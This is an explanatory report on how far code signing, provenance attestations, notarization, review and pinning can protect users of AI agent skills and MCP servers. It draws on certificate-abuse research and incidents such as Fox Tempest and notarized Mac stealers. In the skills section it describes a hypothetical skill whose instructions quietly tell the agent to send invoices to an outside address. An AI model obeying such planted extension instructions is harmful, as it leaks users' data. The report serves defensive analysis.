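# Can provenance and code signing secure third-party extensions for AI agents?

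## What do signing, provenance, notarization and review each check?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks for a user by reading files, running commands, calling web services and using the accounts the user has connected. Most agent products accept third-party add-ons, called "agent extensions" here. The simplest is a skill. In Agent Skills, a format Anthropic developed, a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and optional scripts and reference material. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) reports that the format was published as an open standard in December 2025. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full instructions, follows them and runs the bundled scripts as needed. An MCP server is a program that offers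 tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between AI applications and outside data. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* distinguishes local servers, which typically run on the user's machine, from remote ones, which run on the provider's infrastructure and respond over HTTP. A plugin bundles skills, servers or other components into one package for one agent product.

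These add-ons usually inherit the agent's own access. Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Security Best Practices* says local servers run on the same machine as the agent's client software, and recommends warning users that they run with the client's privileges. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, reports that skills in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, also run with the agent's full system privileges. MCP servers declare their tools, but only the form of the inputs and outputs. A server that offers to search files may also run arbitrary shell commands, and Bhardwaj points out that the protocol has no mechanism to detect this. A sandbox can limit an extension's access by confining it to chosen files and network addresses. Without one, installing an extension is close to letting its author use the computer.

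An invented example helps distinguish the checks. Mira, a bookkeeper, writes a harmless skill that totals invoices. Its SKILL.md instructs the agent to find the invoices in a folder the user names, and a forty-line Python script adds up the amounts and writes them to a spreadsheet. Mira keeps the source in a public repository, a build service packs it into an archive, and a registry and a marketplace distribute the archive. Tomas, who has never met Mira, installs it. Somebody could alter or replace the skill at any of these steps.

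### Who approved this, and has it changed?

Code signing answers both questions with one calculation. Mira's signing tool first computes a hash of the archive f, written H(f). A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length (256 bits), and its design makes it infeasible to find a second file with the same number. The tool then combines the hash with Mira's private key, a secret that only she should control:

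s = Sign(private key, H(f))

The archive comes with the signature s and a public key that pairs with the private one. Tomas's computer receives a file f′, which may not be the one Mira signed. It computes H(f′) itself and runs Verify(public key, H(f′), s). The check succeeds only if f′ has the same hash as the file Mira signed and s came from the matching private key. If anyone changed one line of the script in transit, the hashes differ and the check fails.

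The guarantee depends on the strength of the hash function. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues describe how the makers of the 2012 Flame malware forged a certificate by exploiting collisions in MD5, an older hash function. Microsoft deprecated MD5 certificates the next year, and such forgery has since become largely impractical.

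So far the calculation has tied the file to a key, but anyone can generate a key. To tie the key to her name, Mira applies to a certificate authority, a company that operating systems trust to check publishers' identities. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) sets out what the authority must do. For an individual, it can inspect a government photo ID, verify her address, and then confirm that the request is genuine, for instance by examining her and her ID over a web camera. The authority then issues a certificate, a file that binds her name to her public key and carries the authority's own signature. Nobody examines the skill during this process, and the Forum's rules state that the certificate identifies the publisher, not any particular piece of software. The rules take only limited account of the publisher's reputation. Authorities should consult at least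 one database of known or suspected producers of malicious code, and they must refuse a new certificate to anyone they have found to have signed such code on purpose.

Tomas's computer still has to check whether it can trust the certificate. The authority's issuing key signed Mira's certificate, and a root key signed the issuing key's certificate. The computer follows this chain to the root's public key, which it already stores as a "trust anchor". *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, explains that this extra layer lets the authority replace a stolen issuing key without changing the trust anchor on every computer.

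According to the same paper, a valid signature proves "who was in control of the code at the time it was signed". Control is a weaker claim than authorship, because a thief who can use Mira's key can produce signatures that verify as hers.

### How a signature outlives its certificate, and how it ends

Under the Forum's rules, a certificate issued since March 2026 may last at most 460 days, so one that Mira obtained on 1 April 2026 would expire by early July 2027. Without a timestamp, her skill would then fail verification even though it hadn't changed. When Mira signs the skill in May 2026, her tool therefore sends the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service with its own key and a synchronized clock, which adds the time and signs the result. A computer that checks the skill in 2028 can confirm that Mira's certificate was valid when she signed, so it accepts the signature.

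Zhao and colleagues note that a harmful file with a timestamp can also keep passing verification indefinitely unless somebody intervenes. The certificate authority can intervene by revoking the certificate, which means declaring it invalid and publishing this in a list or through an online status service. The Forum's rules require the authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours once it has evidence that the publisher lost control of its key, or reasonable assurance that the certificate was used to sign "suspect code", a term that covers malware.

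The effective date of a revocation matters. Suppose a thief gains the use of Mira's key on 10 September 2026 and signs a malicious version on 15 September, but Mira doesn't notice until 1 October.

- If the authority dates the revocation 1 October, the malicious version still passes, because its timestamp is earlier.
- With a date of 10 September the malicious version fails and Mira's release from May survives.
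- If the authority plays safe and chooses April, it kills her genuine release as well.

CA/Browser Forum rules therefore allow authorities to backdate a revocation, and for a compromised key they recommend the earliest date of suspected compromise. The authority has to work out that date from its own investigation, often with poor evidence. Authorities must reissue their revocation lists at least every seven days, and a list may remain current for up to ten, so a computer relying on a saved copy can miss a revocation for days. More basically, revocation starts only after someone has recognised the harm, so it doesn't protect Tomas if he installed the file the week before.

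### Where was it built?

Tomas could read the forty lines of Python in Mira's repository and find nothing wrong, but her signature on the archive would not show that the archive contains those lines. A provenance attestation links the archive to the repository. The build service that assembled the archive signs a record of the source repository, the build process and the hash of the result, and Tomas's computer compares the record with the file it received.

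SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that grades builds by how well they resist tampering, distinguishes build integrity from source integrity. Build integrity means that the package was built from the correct, unmodified sources using the producer's own recipe. Source integrity means that the source represents "the intent of the producer" and that nobody modified it after acceptance. A repository full of malware can fully meet this definition if the producer intended to write malware.

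Trusted publishing is a related measure that changes the credential used to upload a package to the registry. Publishers have traditionally stored a long-lived token in their build settings, and anyone who copies the token can publish in their name. With trusted publishing, Mira registers one build workflow in her repository. The build service confirms the workflow's identity through OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming an identity from one online service to another, and the registry returns a temporary token. On PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, the token lasts at most fifteen minutes, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations* for trusted publishing. Trusted publishing for npm, the JavaScript registry, became generally available in July 2025, and packages published this way carry provenance attestations by default, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing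 with OIDC is generally available* (2025).

PyPI builds its attestations on a related method called "keyless" signing, although the method does use keys. The workflow obtains an identity token from its build service and generates a fresh pair of keys. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, a certificate authority run by the Sigstore project. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate binding the workflow's identity to the key. The workflow signs the package and can then discard the private key, so no lasting key remains to be stolen. Because Fulcio has to be trusted, Sigstore records its certificates and the signing events in two public logs that anyone can monitor. PyPI treats an attestation as verified only if it comes with proof of entry in both. Unlike the certificate Mira got by showing her passport, this one identifies a repository and a workflow, and the person behind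 them may be anonymous.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* page for attestations warns that an attestation shows where a package came from, but not whether to trust that source. In practice, attestations are useful for detecting changes in where releases come from. If every release of the invoice skill has come from Mira's repository and the next comes from somewhere else or has no attestation, software can notice the difference automatically. But Tomas still has to decide at the start that Mira's repository is the right one, and his only basis may be that it was the first one he saw.

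Trusted publishing also shifts what needs protecting to the registered workflow. PyPI cautions that a weakness in that workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential, because anyone who can change or trigger the workflow can publish through it.

### Does it look harmful?

Only notarization and marketplace review examine the content. Notarization is Apple's automated malware check for Mac software that developers distribute outside its store. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* strictly separates it from signing. The developer's signature shows that the software has not changed since it was signed. Anyone in the distribution chain may submit the software for notarization, which proves that Apple received a copy and found no known malware in it. Apple then issues a "ticket" and stores it on its servers. Anyone can attach the ticket to the app without affecting the developer's signature.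 When a user opens a downloaded app, a macOS component called Gatekeeper checks both the signature and the notarization. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026) describes how a quarantine mark on the download triggers this check.

Notarization checks for known malware, so a clean result means only that Apple found nothing it could recognise on the day. Apple's requirement also applies to apps, and Mira's folder of instructions is not an app. If she packaged her script as a Mac app, notarization would cover that app but would provide little assurance about the sentences in SKILL.md.

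Marketplace review covers any check a store or registry makes before or after listing, from an automated scan to a person reading the code. In the strictest arrangement, which Cooper and colleagues describe for application stores, the operator verifies the developer's identity, vets the app, and then signs it with a key that the store controls. Users' devices can refuse anything without that signature. Because the store signs only after vetting, the signature records a judgment about the app's content. It looks the same from the outside as an ordinary application signature, but Cooper and colleagues contrast the two because in ordinary signing the operating-system vendor vets nothing and may leave the user to decide whether to trust the developer.

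Registries have traditionally been relatively permissive, though they are adding checks. npm maintainers can now stage a release and approve it later, and since September 2026 they can approve it only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Review practices vary widely among agent marketplaces. If the invoice skill passed review, that would establish that one reviewer or scanner found no reason to reject one version under that marketplace's policy. Bhardwaj quotes the documentation for Cisco's skill scanner on this limitation: "no findings does not mean no risk".

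### Is it the version I chose?

Pinning needs no authority. Tomas reads version 1.2 of the skill, likes it, and records its hash. His agent then rejects any file with a different hash. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, a tool that does this for MCP servers by keeping SHA-512 hashes of their configurations in a lockfile. It detects unauthorized changes but does not analyse behaviour.

A pin can block an old version that a signature would still accept. Mira's version 1.0 had a bug, but her signature on it remains valid, so somebody who controls the download could serve Tomas the old file and it would verify. As a partial remedy for updates, Cooper and colleagues recommend signing the version number too and accepting only newer versions. A pin prevents the swap by accepting only one exact file, but it also keeps Tomas on version 1.2 when Mira fixes a security hole in it. A pin also requires a file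 to hash, so Tomas can't pin the code of a remote MCP server, which runs on someone else's computer where he can neither inspect it nor keep it from changing.

### How a malicious extension gets through

Harmful items reach users by five main routes, and SLSA lists a known case from ordinary software for each.

**An unknown publisher** uploads something harmful as their own work. SpySheriff, which purported to be anti-spyware and was itself malicious, is the standard example.

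**An impostor** passes for someone else. A similar name is often enough. One attacker uploaded a package whose name resembled that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool. More ambitious impostors deceive the certificate authority. Zhao and colleagues distinguish those who use the identity of a real person or company from those who invent one, such as a shell company. Windows shows software signed under either kind of identity as coming from a verified developer.

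**A stolen key or account** lets an attacker publish as the real author. At Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that users downloaded directly.

In **a hijacked build**, an attacker adds malicious behaviour while the source is being built into a package. The attackers who compromised SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, did this by planting an implant in the build platform that altered each build.

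**A change after approval** is a malicious update to an item that was harmless when approved. In the event-stream case, an attacker controlled a harmless component that other software depended on, and published a malicious version of it with no matching change in the source code.

Applied to Mira's skill, the checks on origin and integrity would give these results:

| Route | Signature | Provenance attestation | Pin to an earlier good copy |
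|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown publisher | Passes, with the stranger's name | Passes, with the stranger's repository | No good copy exists |
| Impostor | Passes under another name, or under Mira's if the authority accepted a false identity | Points to a repository that is not Mira's | Protects Tomas, but no new user |
| Stolen key or account | Passes under Mira's name | Missing or wrong, unless the thief can also change her repository | Keeps the old version |
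| Hijacked build | Passes under Mira's name | May pass if the intruder controls the build service | Keeps the old version |
| Change after approval, by Mira herself | Passes | Passes | Keeps the old version until Tomas updates |

Signatures stop none of the five attacks outright, but they do stop a sixth, in which someone without a key tampers with the file on its way to the user. That is perhaps why tampering no longer heads the list. Provenance does better against impostors and thieves, but only if someone has recorded which repository to expect and the installing software checks the provenance against that record. Notarization and review have no column because their result depends more on whether a scanner or reviewer can recognise the harm in the version they examined than on the route of attack.

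### Origin and behaviour

Signatures, certificates, attestations and pins are evidence of which key, person or repository a file came from and whether it has changed since. They don't establish what the publisher intends or what the extension does once an agent runs it. SLSA's stated scope excludes organizations that produce malicious software on purpose.

Evidence of origin can still help against malicious code. A hash or an attestation can show that the file a user receives is the one the reviewer saw, and without that match the review means little. Provenance can also force an attacker to put the harmful code in a public repository, where others might find it. A verified name gives a marketplace somebody to ban. Each of these benefits depends on someone examining the content or acting on a discovery.

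Skills widen the gap between the two kinds of fact, because part of a skill is prose, and its effect depends on what an agent does after reading it. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, warns that a malicious skill can direct Claude to use tools or run code in ways that don't match the skill's stated purpose. If Mira added a sentence to SKILL.md asking the agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address, the new version would still carry her genuine signature and a correct attestation from her repository.

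## How does malicious Windows software come to carry a valid signature?

Mira's harmful update was invented, but many real malicious Windows programs also carry genuine signatures. Windows checks programs' signatures through Authenticode, Microsoft's code-signing standard, and warns the user if a signature is missing, invalid or untrusted, so people who spread malware have a reason to want valid, trusted signatures. Zhao and colleagues collected 3,216,113 signed malicious Windows files and linked them to 43,286 certificates. Of these certificates, 11,797 came from publicly trusted authorities and had been used to sign malware. The authorities had revoked only 2,072 of them, or 17.56%.

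Most of the files in the totals either are not malware in the strict sense or do not have a valid signature.

### What is in the three million files?

The researchers combined signed files from two sources. VirusShare, a public malware repository, released 6.9 million samples between October 2020 and October 2024, of which 176,968 were signed Windows programs. A security company contributed another 3.8 million signed files, gathered since 2006 from its customers' computers and from exchanges with other vendors. The researchers checked all of these on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus engines, and kept those that at least three engines labelled malicious. They classified a file as a potentially unwanted program, such as adware, if at least half of a panel of eleven engines labelled it that way, and the rest as malware, such as trojans and ransomware. Raising or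 lowering either threshold by one step changed every count by less than 5%.

To find out how each file got its signature, the researchers first ran SignTool, Microsoft's verification program, and found two crude methods. Some attackers attach a signature that doesn't match the file, often one copied from other software, and others use a certificate they made themselves, which doesn't chain to a trusted root. Windows warns of an unknown developer in both cases. The remaining files all had certificates from publicly trusted authorities, so whoever signed them could use the private key.

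For this last group, the researchers had to rely on the reason codes that certificate authorities can publish when they revoke a certificate. They counted "key compromise" as a stolen key. They took "privilege withdrawn" to mean that the attacker had obtained the certificate directly, and then looked for its holder in OpenCorporates, a database of company registrations. If the company was listed, they assumed that someone had stolen its identity, and if not, they assumed that someone had invented the company. They extended these labels to other certificates with the same key or name.

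| How the file got its signature | Malware files | Unwanted-program files | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | 1,092,762 | 194,353 | 20,672 |
| Certificate with no trusted root | 9,872 | 5,163 | 8,259 |
| Public authority, stolen key | 7,010 | 14,981 | 284 |
| Public authority, stolen identity | 2,933 | 137 | 193 |
| Public authority, fake identity | 1,071 | 409 | 125 |
| Public authority, method unknown | 217,469 | 1,670,261 | 22,650 |
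| Total | 1,330,838 | 1,885,275 | 43,286 |

(Some certificates and a few files with two signatures appear in more than one row, so the rows add up to more than the totals.)

In total, 82.1% of the malware files have invalid signatures. Only 228,206 of the malware files, about 17%, carry a certificate from a public authority, compared with 89.4% of unwanted programs. Unwanted programs make up about 88% of all the files with a public certificate. One reason may be that adware is an industry with its own suppliers. For example, the adware platform InstallCore applied for certificates and signed files for the developers who used it.

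According to Zhao and colleagues, Platon Kotzias and colleagues published the first analysis of this kind of abuse in 2015 and found a similar imbalance, with malware making up only 5% to 12% of cases. In the newer collection, malware also makes up about 12% of the files with public certificates, but half of those certificates had signed at least some malware.

Zhao and colleagues' table puts the share of invalid signatures at 82.1% of malware files, 40.0% of all files and about 48% of certificates. The 82.1% is the figure to use for signed malware. Zhao and colleagues also twice give the share as 89.5%, without stating what it is a share of. That figure may describe only the older files, since it comes with a remark that invalid signatures were dominant before 2017, but the paper has no breakdown that would confirm this.

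A bigger gap is the row for unknown methods, which holds 95% of the malware with a public certificate, because the certificate authorities had either not revoked the certificate or not given a usable reason for revoking it. The division between stolen and fake identities is also unreliable. If an attacker properly registers a shell company, the database lists it and the researchers' classification counts its identity as stolen. A real company missing from the database counts as fake, and the database covered 90% of the fifty entities the researchers checked. The table is good evidence that all three methods occur, but weak evidence of how common each one is.

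### What can't be learned from signed malware alone?

Nobody can work out from a collection of signed malicious files how much malware carries a signature, or how likely a signed program is to be malicious. Both are fractions, and the collection supplies only the top of each. Two worlds with invented figures show the problem:

| Invented figures | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs with a signature | 1,000 | 1,000 |
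| Malicious programs without one | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Harmless programs with a signature | 9,000 | 999,000 |
| Share of malicious programs that carry a signature | 50% | 1% |
| Chance that a signed program is malicious | 10% | 0.1% |

Two hypothetical worlds could contain the same thousand signed malicious programs. In World A, half of all malicious programs are signed and one in ten signed programs is malicious, while in World B both proportions are small. A researcher who collected all thousand programs could not tell from them which world they came from.

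The real data have the same limitation. The security company supplied only signed files, so its unsigned malware wasn't counted. VirusShare's 176,968 signed programs are 2.5% of its 6.9 million samples, but the repository also accepts files that aren't Windows programs. To compare certificate authorities, Zhao and colleagues also assembled 15,190,141 harmless signed programs. Malware makes up 1.5% of the total when these are combined with the malware that has public certificates. Adding the unwanted programs raises the harmful share to 11.2%. Neither figure describes what a Windows user would come across, because the harmful and harmless files came from separate collections, whose sizes depend on where and for how long people gathered them.

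The number of files signed with stolen keys or with stolen or fake identities was four times as high in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years. Attackers may well have turned to these methods, as the researchers conclude, but some of the increase could reflect which samples were available to the collectors, because more than three quarters of the malware with a dated signature is from after 2017.

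Undetected malware is missing altogether. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) estimated how much is missed with mark-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. It infers the size of a population from the overlap between separate catches. By their estimate, even a large antivirus vendor sees only about 36.5% of all compromised certificates.

### Where do the certificates come from?

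Some attackers steal a publisher's key. Trend Micro recounts that the Stuxnet malware, which targeted industrial control systems, was found in 2010 to carry a stolen signature from the Taiwanese chipmaker Realtek. Such thefts are hard to notice because the real owner keeps signing software as before. Zhao and colleagues found that 78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless software after the theft. Malware signed with a stolen key took an average of 66 days from signing to its first detection on VirusTotal, compared with 25 days when attackers used stolen identities and 39 days when they used fake ones.

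Key theft has probably become less important. Publishers now usually keep the key on a hardware token. In *Code-signing certificate abuse in the Black Basta chat leaks*, Walton (2025), of the security company Expel, calls key theft very rare and says that criminals now most often get a certificate by impersonating a company to the certificate authority.

Walton's evidence comes from almost 200,000 leaked chat messages of the ransomware gang Black Basta, covering the year from September 2023. At least 28 certificates appear in the messages, and the gang's numbering ran up to 101, so there may have been many more. Some criminals specialise in impersonating companies to obtain certificates, which they then sell. Black Basta paid about $4,000 for one with "extended validation" (EV), the grade for which authorities check a company's identity most thoroughly. When a member asked what would happen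 without a certificate, one of the leaders replied that it would be better not to send the malware out at all.

The names on these certificates often have nothing to do with the software. Walton shows a fake copy of Adobe Photoshop with a signature from Just Add Water Italian Pizza Bread Pasta Mix Ltd. The signature was valid and Windows displayed the name correctly, but the user had to realise that this company was unlikely to publish Photoshop.

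Weak public records may explain some of the failures. Certificate authorities confirm that a company exists partly by consulting government data and company databases, whose quality differs between countries. Among the fake identities that Zhao and colleagues found, the most common countries were Russia, Armenia and Vietnam, though Armenia ranks only 85th among the countries of certificate holders with harmless software. More expensive authorities don't seem to do better checks. The researchers compared the prices of ten large authorities and found no significant relationship between price and the number of abused certificates.

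Criminals have traded in code-signing certificates for years. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that found ordinary certificates on sale for $350 to $1,000 and EV certificates for $1,600 to $3,000. It also found that about 60% of the abused certificates had signed malware within a month of being issued. That pattern fits criminals applying for certificates in order to abuse them better than it fits theft, because thieves would have to act very quickly. Black Basta's $4,000 suggests that EV certificates have since become more expensive. Identity checks thus seem to make attackers pay more to sign malware. This may keep out those who expect to earn little, but a ransomware gang can treat it as a business expense.

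Attackers can also target the authority itself. In April 2026, somebody posing as a customer infected two computers belonging to the support team at DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities. The attacker then used the team's access to obtain EV certificates that Expel describes as intended for DigiCert's customers, so stricter identity checks on those customers would not have prevented the theft. The attacker stole 27 certificates, according to Risky Business' *DigiCert hacked with a malicious screensaver file*, and DigiCert revoked 60, according to Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware*. Expel later attributed the attack to part of GoldenEyeDog, a Chinese cybercrime group that The Hacker News (2026) describes as active since at least 2015.

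### How well does revocation work?

The 24-hour deadline for revoking a certificate starts only when the certificate authority has good evidence of abuse, and getting that evidence can take months. Kim and colleagues found that authorities revoked compromised certificates an average of 171.4 days after the malware appeared in the wild. According to Zhao and colleagues, authorities still mostly wait for customers and outsiders to report abuse and rarely look for it themselves.

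DigiCert's response shows how much revocation depends on detecting the theft. The company revoked the stolen certificates within 24 hours of discovering them, and SANS reports that it dated each revocation to the day of issue, which invalidated everything the attacker had signed. But according to SecurityWeek, the attack took place on 2 April, and DigiCert identified one infected computer the next day and the other only on 14 April.

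The 17.56% revocation rate is lower than the 24.3% that Kim's group reported in 2017, in the first systematic study of signed malware. That study covered only 111 certificates, and authorities had revoked 27 of them. Chance alone could shift the rate in such a small sample by about eight percentage points in either direction, so the difference may not reflect a real decline. In both studies, authorities had left most of the known abused certificates in force. The revocation rate for all abused certificates is presumably lower still, because authorities can't respond to abuse that nobody has noticed.

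Of the 228,206 malware files with public certificates, 178,376 had one that had not been revoked. Some of these would fail a signature check today, for example because the certificate has expired and the file has no timestamp. Zhao and colleagues found that 91,346 still passed SignTool's verification. Windows may still block a file that passes, because SmartScreen checks a program's reputation and antivirus software scans its content.

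Authorities also sometimes date a revocation too late. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,354 revoked certificates that had signed malware with timestamps. For 322 of them, the authority had chosen a date later than the first known abuse, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. Authorities do much better when the applicant was a fraud from the start, because there is no genuine software to protect. They had backdated about 96% of those revocations to the beginning of the certificate's life or earlier.

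Some certificates can no longer be revoked at all. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates", and they arise from a mismatch between timestamps and revocation lists:

1. An authority signs Mira's certificate with an issuing key. By default, Windows also expects the list of revoked certificates to carry a signature from that key.
2. The issuing key's own certificate eventually expires, and the authority may then have to destroy the key.
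3. From then on the authority can't publish a new list that Windows will accept. A timestamp, however, keeps everything that Mira's certificate signed valid.

Once an issuing certificate has expired, the authority can no longer revoke the certificates issued under it, even if someone then discovers that one of them signed malware. Of the 9,725 abused certificates that authorities had not revoked, 3,789, or 39%, met the conditions for this problem. One large authority confirmed to the researchers that it couldn't revoke a certificate they had reported, because the issuing certificate had expired. The number of these "ghost" certificates is bound to grow as more issuing certificates expire. Authorities could avoid the problem by signing their revocation lists with a separate key, but Windows would have to change how it checks those lists.

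Even after a prompt and correctly dated revocation, the attacker can apply for another certificate. The authority is supposed to reject known offenders, but it can only do so if it recognises them. In one case Sectigo, another large authority, revoked two certificates after malware appeared, and the same attacker then used fake identities to obtain sixteen more from Sectigo. It eventually revoked seven of those.

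Revocation hurts criminals. Walton points out that browsers and operating systems treat a file with a revoked certificate as worse than an unsigned one, and the gang has to pay for a replacement. How long that delays them depends on their stock of spare certificates. A Black Basta member who complained that a certificate had stopped working was told that a new one was already there. Rogue Authority's *A font with no letters* (2026), a malware analysis conducted and written up by an AI agent, describes a recent example. After an authority revoked the certificate on a fake document reader, the distributors signed the same build with a certificate from the same authority in another person's name.

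### Fox Tempest and the three-day certificate

If revocation is slow, certificates could expire sooner. DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* explains that an industry ballot cut the maximum lifetime from 39 months to about 15. Microsoft already had a cloud signing service, first called Trusted Signing and now Artifact Signing, whose certificates last 72 hours. Criminals have abused that service on a large scale, so there is some evidence of what short lifetimes achieve.

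A group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold signatures as a service from at least May 2025. Customers, including ransomware gangs, uploaded malware to a website and received it back signed by Microsoft's own service. The order form listed prices of $5,000, $7,500 and $9,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue. Fox Tempest created more than a thousand certificates through hundreds of Azure accounts. Opening a signing account requires a detailed identity check, which the group "very likely" passed with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* instead describes fabricated identities and the impersonation of legitimate organizations, so the exact mix of identities is unclear.

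One customer, a ransomware group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, distributed fake installers for Microsoft Teams through search advertisements. The installers opened a backdoor on the victim's computer, and in some cases the group then deployed the Rhysida ransomware. Microsoft links Fox Tempest's signatures to attacks on healthcare, education, government and finance in several countries, and estimates the proceeds in the millions of dollars.

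In May 2026 Microsoft announced a lawsuit against Fox Tempest. Microsoft seized the group's website and took hundreds of the group's virtual machines offline. By then it had also revoked over a thousand certificates. Fox Tempest responded by trying to move its customers to another company's signing service.

The short lifetime did help in some respects. Microsoft's service issues each publisher a new certificate every day, and the company's *Trusted Signing certificate management* explains that revoking one cancels only the files signed with that day's certificate. An authority therefore has less reason to hesitate than it would with a one-year certificate, whose revocation could break a year of genuine releases. Walton (2025) adds in *Certified OysterLoader* that a three-day lifetime is too short for the usual trade, in which one criminal obtains a certificate and sells it to another. The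 service also keeps the private keys in its own hardware and won't export them, so nobody can copy a publisher's key.

Central control probably mattered as much as the certificates' short lifetime. Because criminals had to keep returning to Microsoft for new certificates, Microsoft could watch their accounts and close them. By October 2025 it had revoked more than 200 certificates connected with the fake Teams installers, most of them before anyone had used them to sign and distribute malware, according to Walton. An authority that issues an ordinary one-year certificate may hear nothing more about it until someone complains.

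However, an early expiry date does not invalidate a signature that has been timestamped. Microsoft advises its customers to add a timestamp, which keeps the signature valid after the certificate expires, even if the file is malicious. In Zhao and colleagues' data, malware first appeared on VirusTotal an average of 51 days after signing. If that held for files signed through Microsoft's service, the certificate would have expired about seven weeks before the malware appeared there, and the file would still pass signature checks until Microsoft revoked the certificate.

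Expiry did not discourage people who obtain certificates by fraud either. They already preferred short ones before Microsoft's service appeared. One-year certificates made up 84% of those that attackers had obtained directly from authorities, compared with 29% of those on harmless software, probably because a longer certificate costs more and is still lost when the authority revokes it. Three-day certificates were impractical to resell, so Fox Tempest kept the accounts and sold signatures to customers, who never needed to hold a certificate.

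The group's thousand certificates are hard to compare with Black Basta's 28 because a single account that renews every day uses thirty certificates in a month. The number of accounts that passed the identity check is a better measure of the failure, and Microsoft puts that number in the hundreds.

Zhao and colleagues found an unusually low rate of abuse among Microsoft's certificates and suggested that the company might be highly effective at preventing it. But their files date from 2024 at the latest, before Fox Tempest began operating. A low rate of past abuse may mean only that criminals hadn't yet found a way to get the certificates, or hadn't needed them.

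Microsoft has since strengthened its verification, but some abuse continues. In November 2026, six months after the seizure, Rogue Authority's *A signed “photo” that installs Python* described a program that posed as a picture from a phone and gave a remote attacker control of the computer. It was signed with a three-day certificate that Microsoft's service had issued in the name of an audio-visual company. Microsoft had revoked the certificate by the time the analysis appeared.

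## Has Apple's notarization kept malware off Macs?

Windows will run a signed program that nobody scanned before its release. Developers who distribute Mac software outside Apple's store must also submit it to Apple for notarization, which includes a malware scan. Notarization hasn't kept malware off Macs. Apple has notarized malicious apps since at least 2020, and most known Mac malware appears never to go through the check. Notarization may be more useful for containing an exposed signing key, as OpenAI had to do twice in 2026.

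### What does Apple check?

Many certificate authorities serve Windows developers, but only Apple issues Developer ID certificates, which identify the makers of Mac software distributed outside its store. Apple also runs the malware scan and writes the operating system that enforces the result. According to Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution*, the notary service checks apps, disk images, installer packages and some other bundles for malicious content and signing errors, usually in less than an hour. Apple says notarization "is not App Review". Since macOS 10.15, Apple has required notarization for all Developer ID software built after 1 June 2019.

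Apple has a separate rule for plug-ins, the code modules that a Mac app can load. An app can load a plug-in from the internet only if Apple has notarized it or the user has approved it in the system settings. A plug-in inherits the permissions of the app that loads it, much as an agent extension inherits the agent's access, and notarization doesn't narrow those permissions.

Apple doesn't rely on the scan alone. Apple's *Mac app security enhancements* describes further layers, including XProtect, a built-in antivirus program that blocks known malware and removes malware that has already run. Users can override Gatekeeper, which checks downloaded apps, and open any software unless an organization that manages their Mac forbids it.

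### Malware that passed the check

Objective-See, a non-profit foundation that studies Mac malware, reported the first known case of notarized malware in August 2020. A website imitating Homebrew, a tool popular with developers, was offering a fake Adobe Flash Player update that Apple had notarized. The update contained Shlayer, a very common program that installs adware. Apple revoked the certificates on Friday, the day of the report. The attackers signed a nearly identical version the same day, and macOS still accepted it on Sunday. The number of known notarized samples eventually passed forty, according to *Apple notarizes dozens of Mac malware samples* by the antivirus company Intego. Intego pointed out that revocation doesn't necessarily help Macs already infected, and that the attackers could register new Developer IDs.

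Later cases involve stealers, which collect passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. In December 2025 researchers at Jamf, a company that manages and secures Apple devices, found a notarized version of a stealer called MacSync. *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025) quotes their explanation that the app retrieved a script from a remote server and ran it. Apple scans an app when it is submitted, so the scan can't recognise harmful code that the app downloads later.

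| Malware | Notarized | Discovered | Certificate revoked | Time trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlayer, first files | By 28 August 2020 | 28 August 2020 | 28 August 2020 | Unknown |
| Shlayer, replacement | 28–30 August 2020 | By 30 August 2020 | After that check | More than a day |
| Stealer described by Attigah and Igbe | 15 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 42 days |
| MacSync | By December 2025 | December 2025 | December 2025 | Unknown |

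The stealer in the third row first appeared on VirusTotal six weeks after Apple notarized it, and Apple revoked the certificate about twelve hours later. These dates come from Attigah and Igbe, but they contradict the pair's claim that many antivirus engines recognised the file before Apple notarized it. Apple promises only that it found no *known* malware, and this file may well have been unknown in July. The harm is that Gatekeeper would have let it run for those six weeks.

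The table includes only malware that somebody caught, so it can't show how often the scan fails. Apple may also have blocked other notarized malware without telling anyone, as *Last Week on My Mac* (2020), from the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company, suggested after the Shlayer case. In 2026 the same website described fraudulent apps as "commonly notarised" and added that even the App Store had supplied some. Attackers also still obtain Developer IDs. *New MacOS Malware Exploits Legitimate Developer ID* (Palmer, 2026) describes CrashStealer, which used one while posing as Apple's crash reporter.

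An app can also change after Gatekeeper has approved it. In July 2026, Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk showed that malware already running on a Mac could replace a downloaded app without triggering a new prompt. Apps from the App Store were not vulnerable. SC Media's *macOS Gatekeeper vulnerability allows app replacement* (2026) reports that Apple closed the case because it considers a completely overwritten app to be locally built and therefore outside these protections. Since the malware must already be on the Mac, an attacker could use this method to hide or gain access to more data, but not to infect the Mac initially.

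### How much Mac malware is signed at all?

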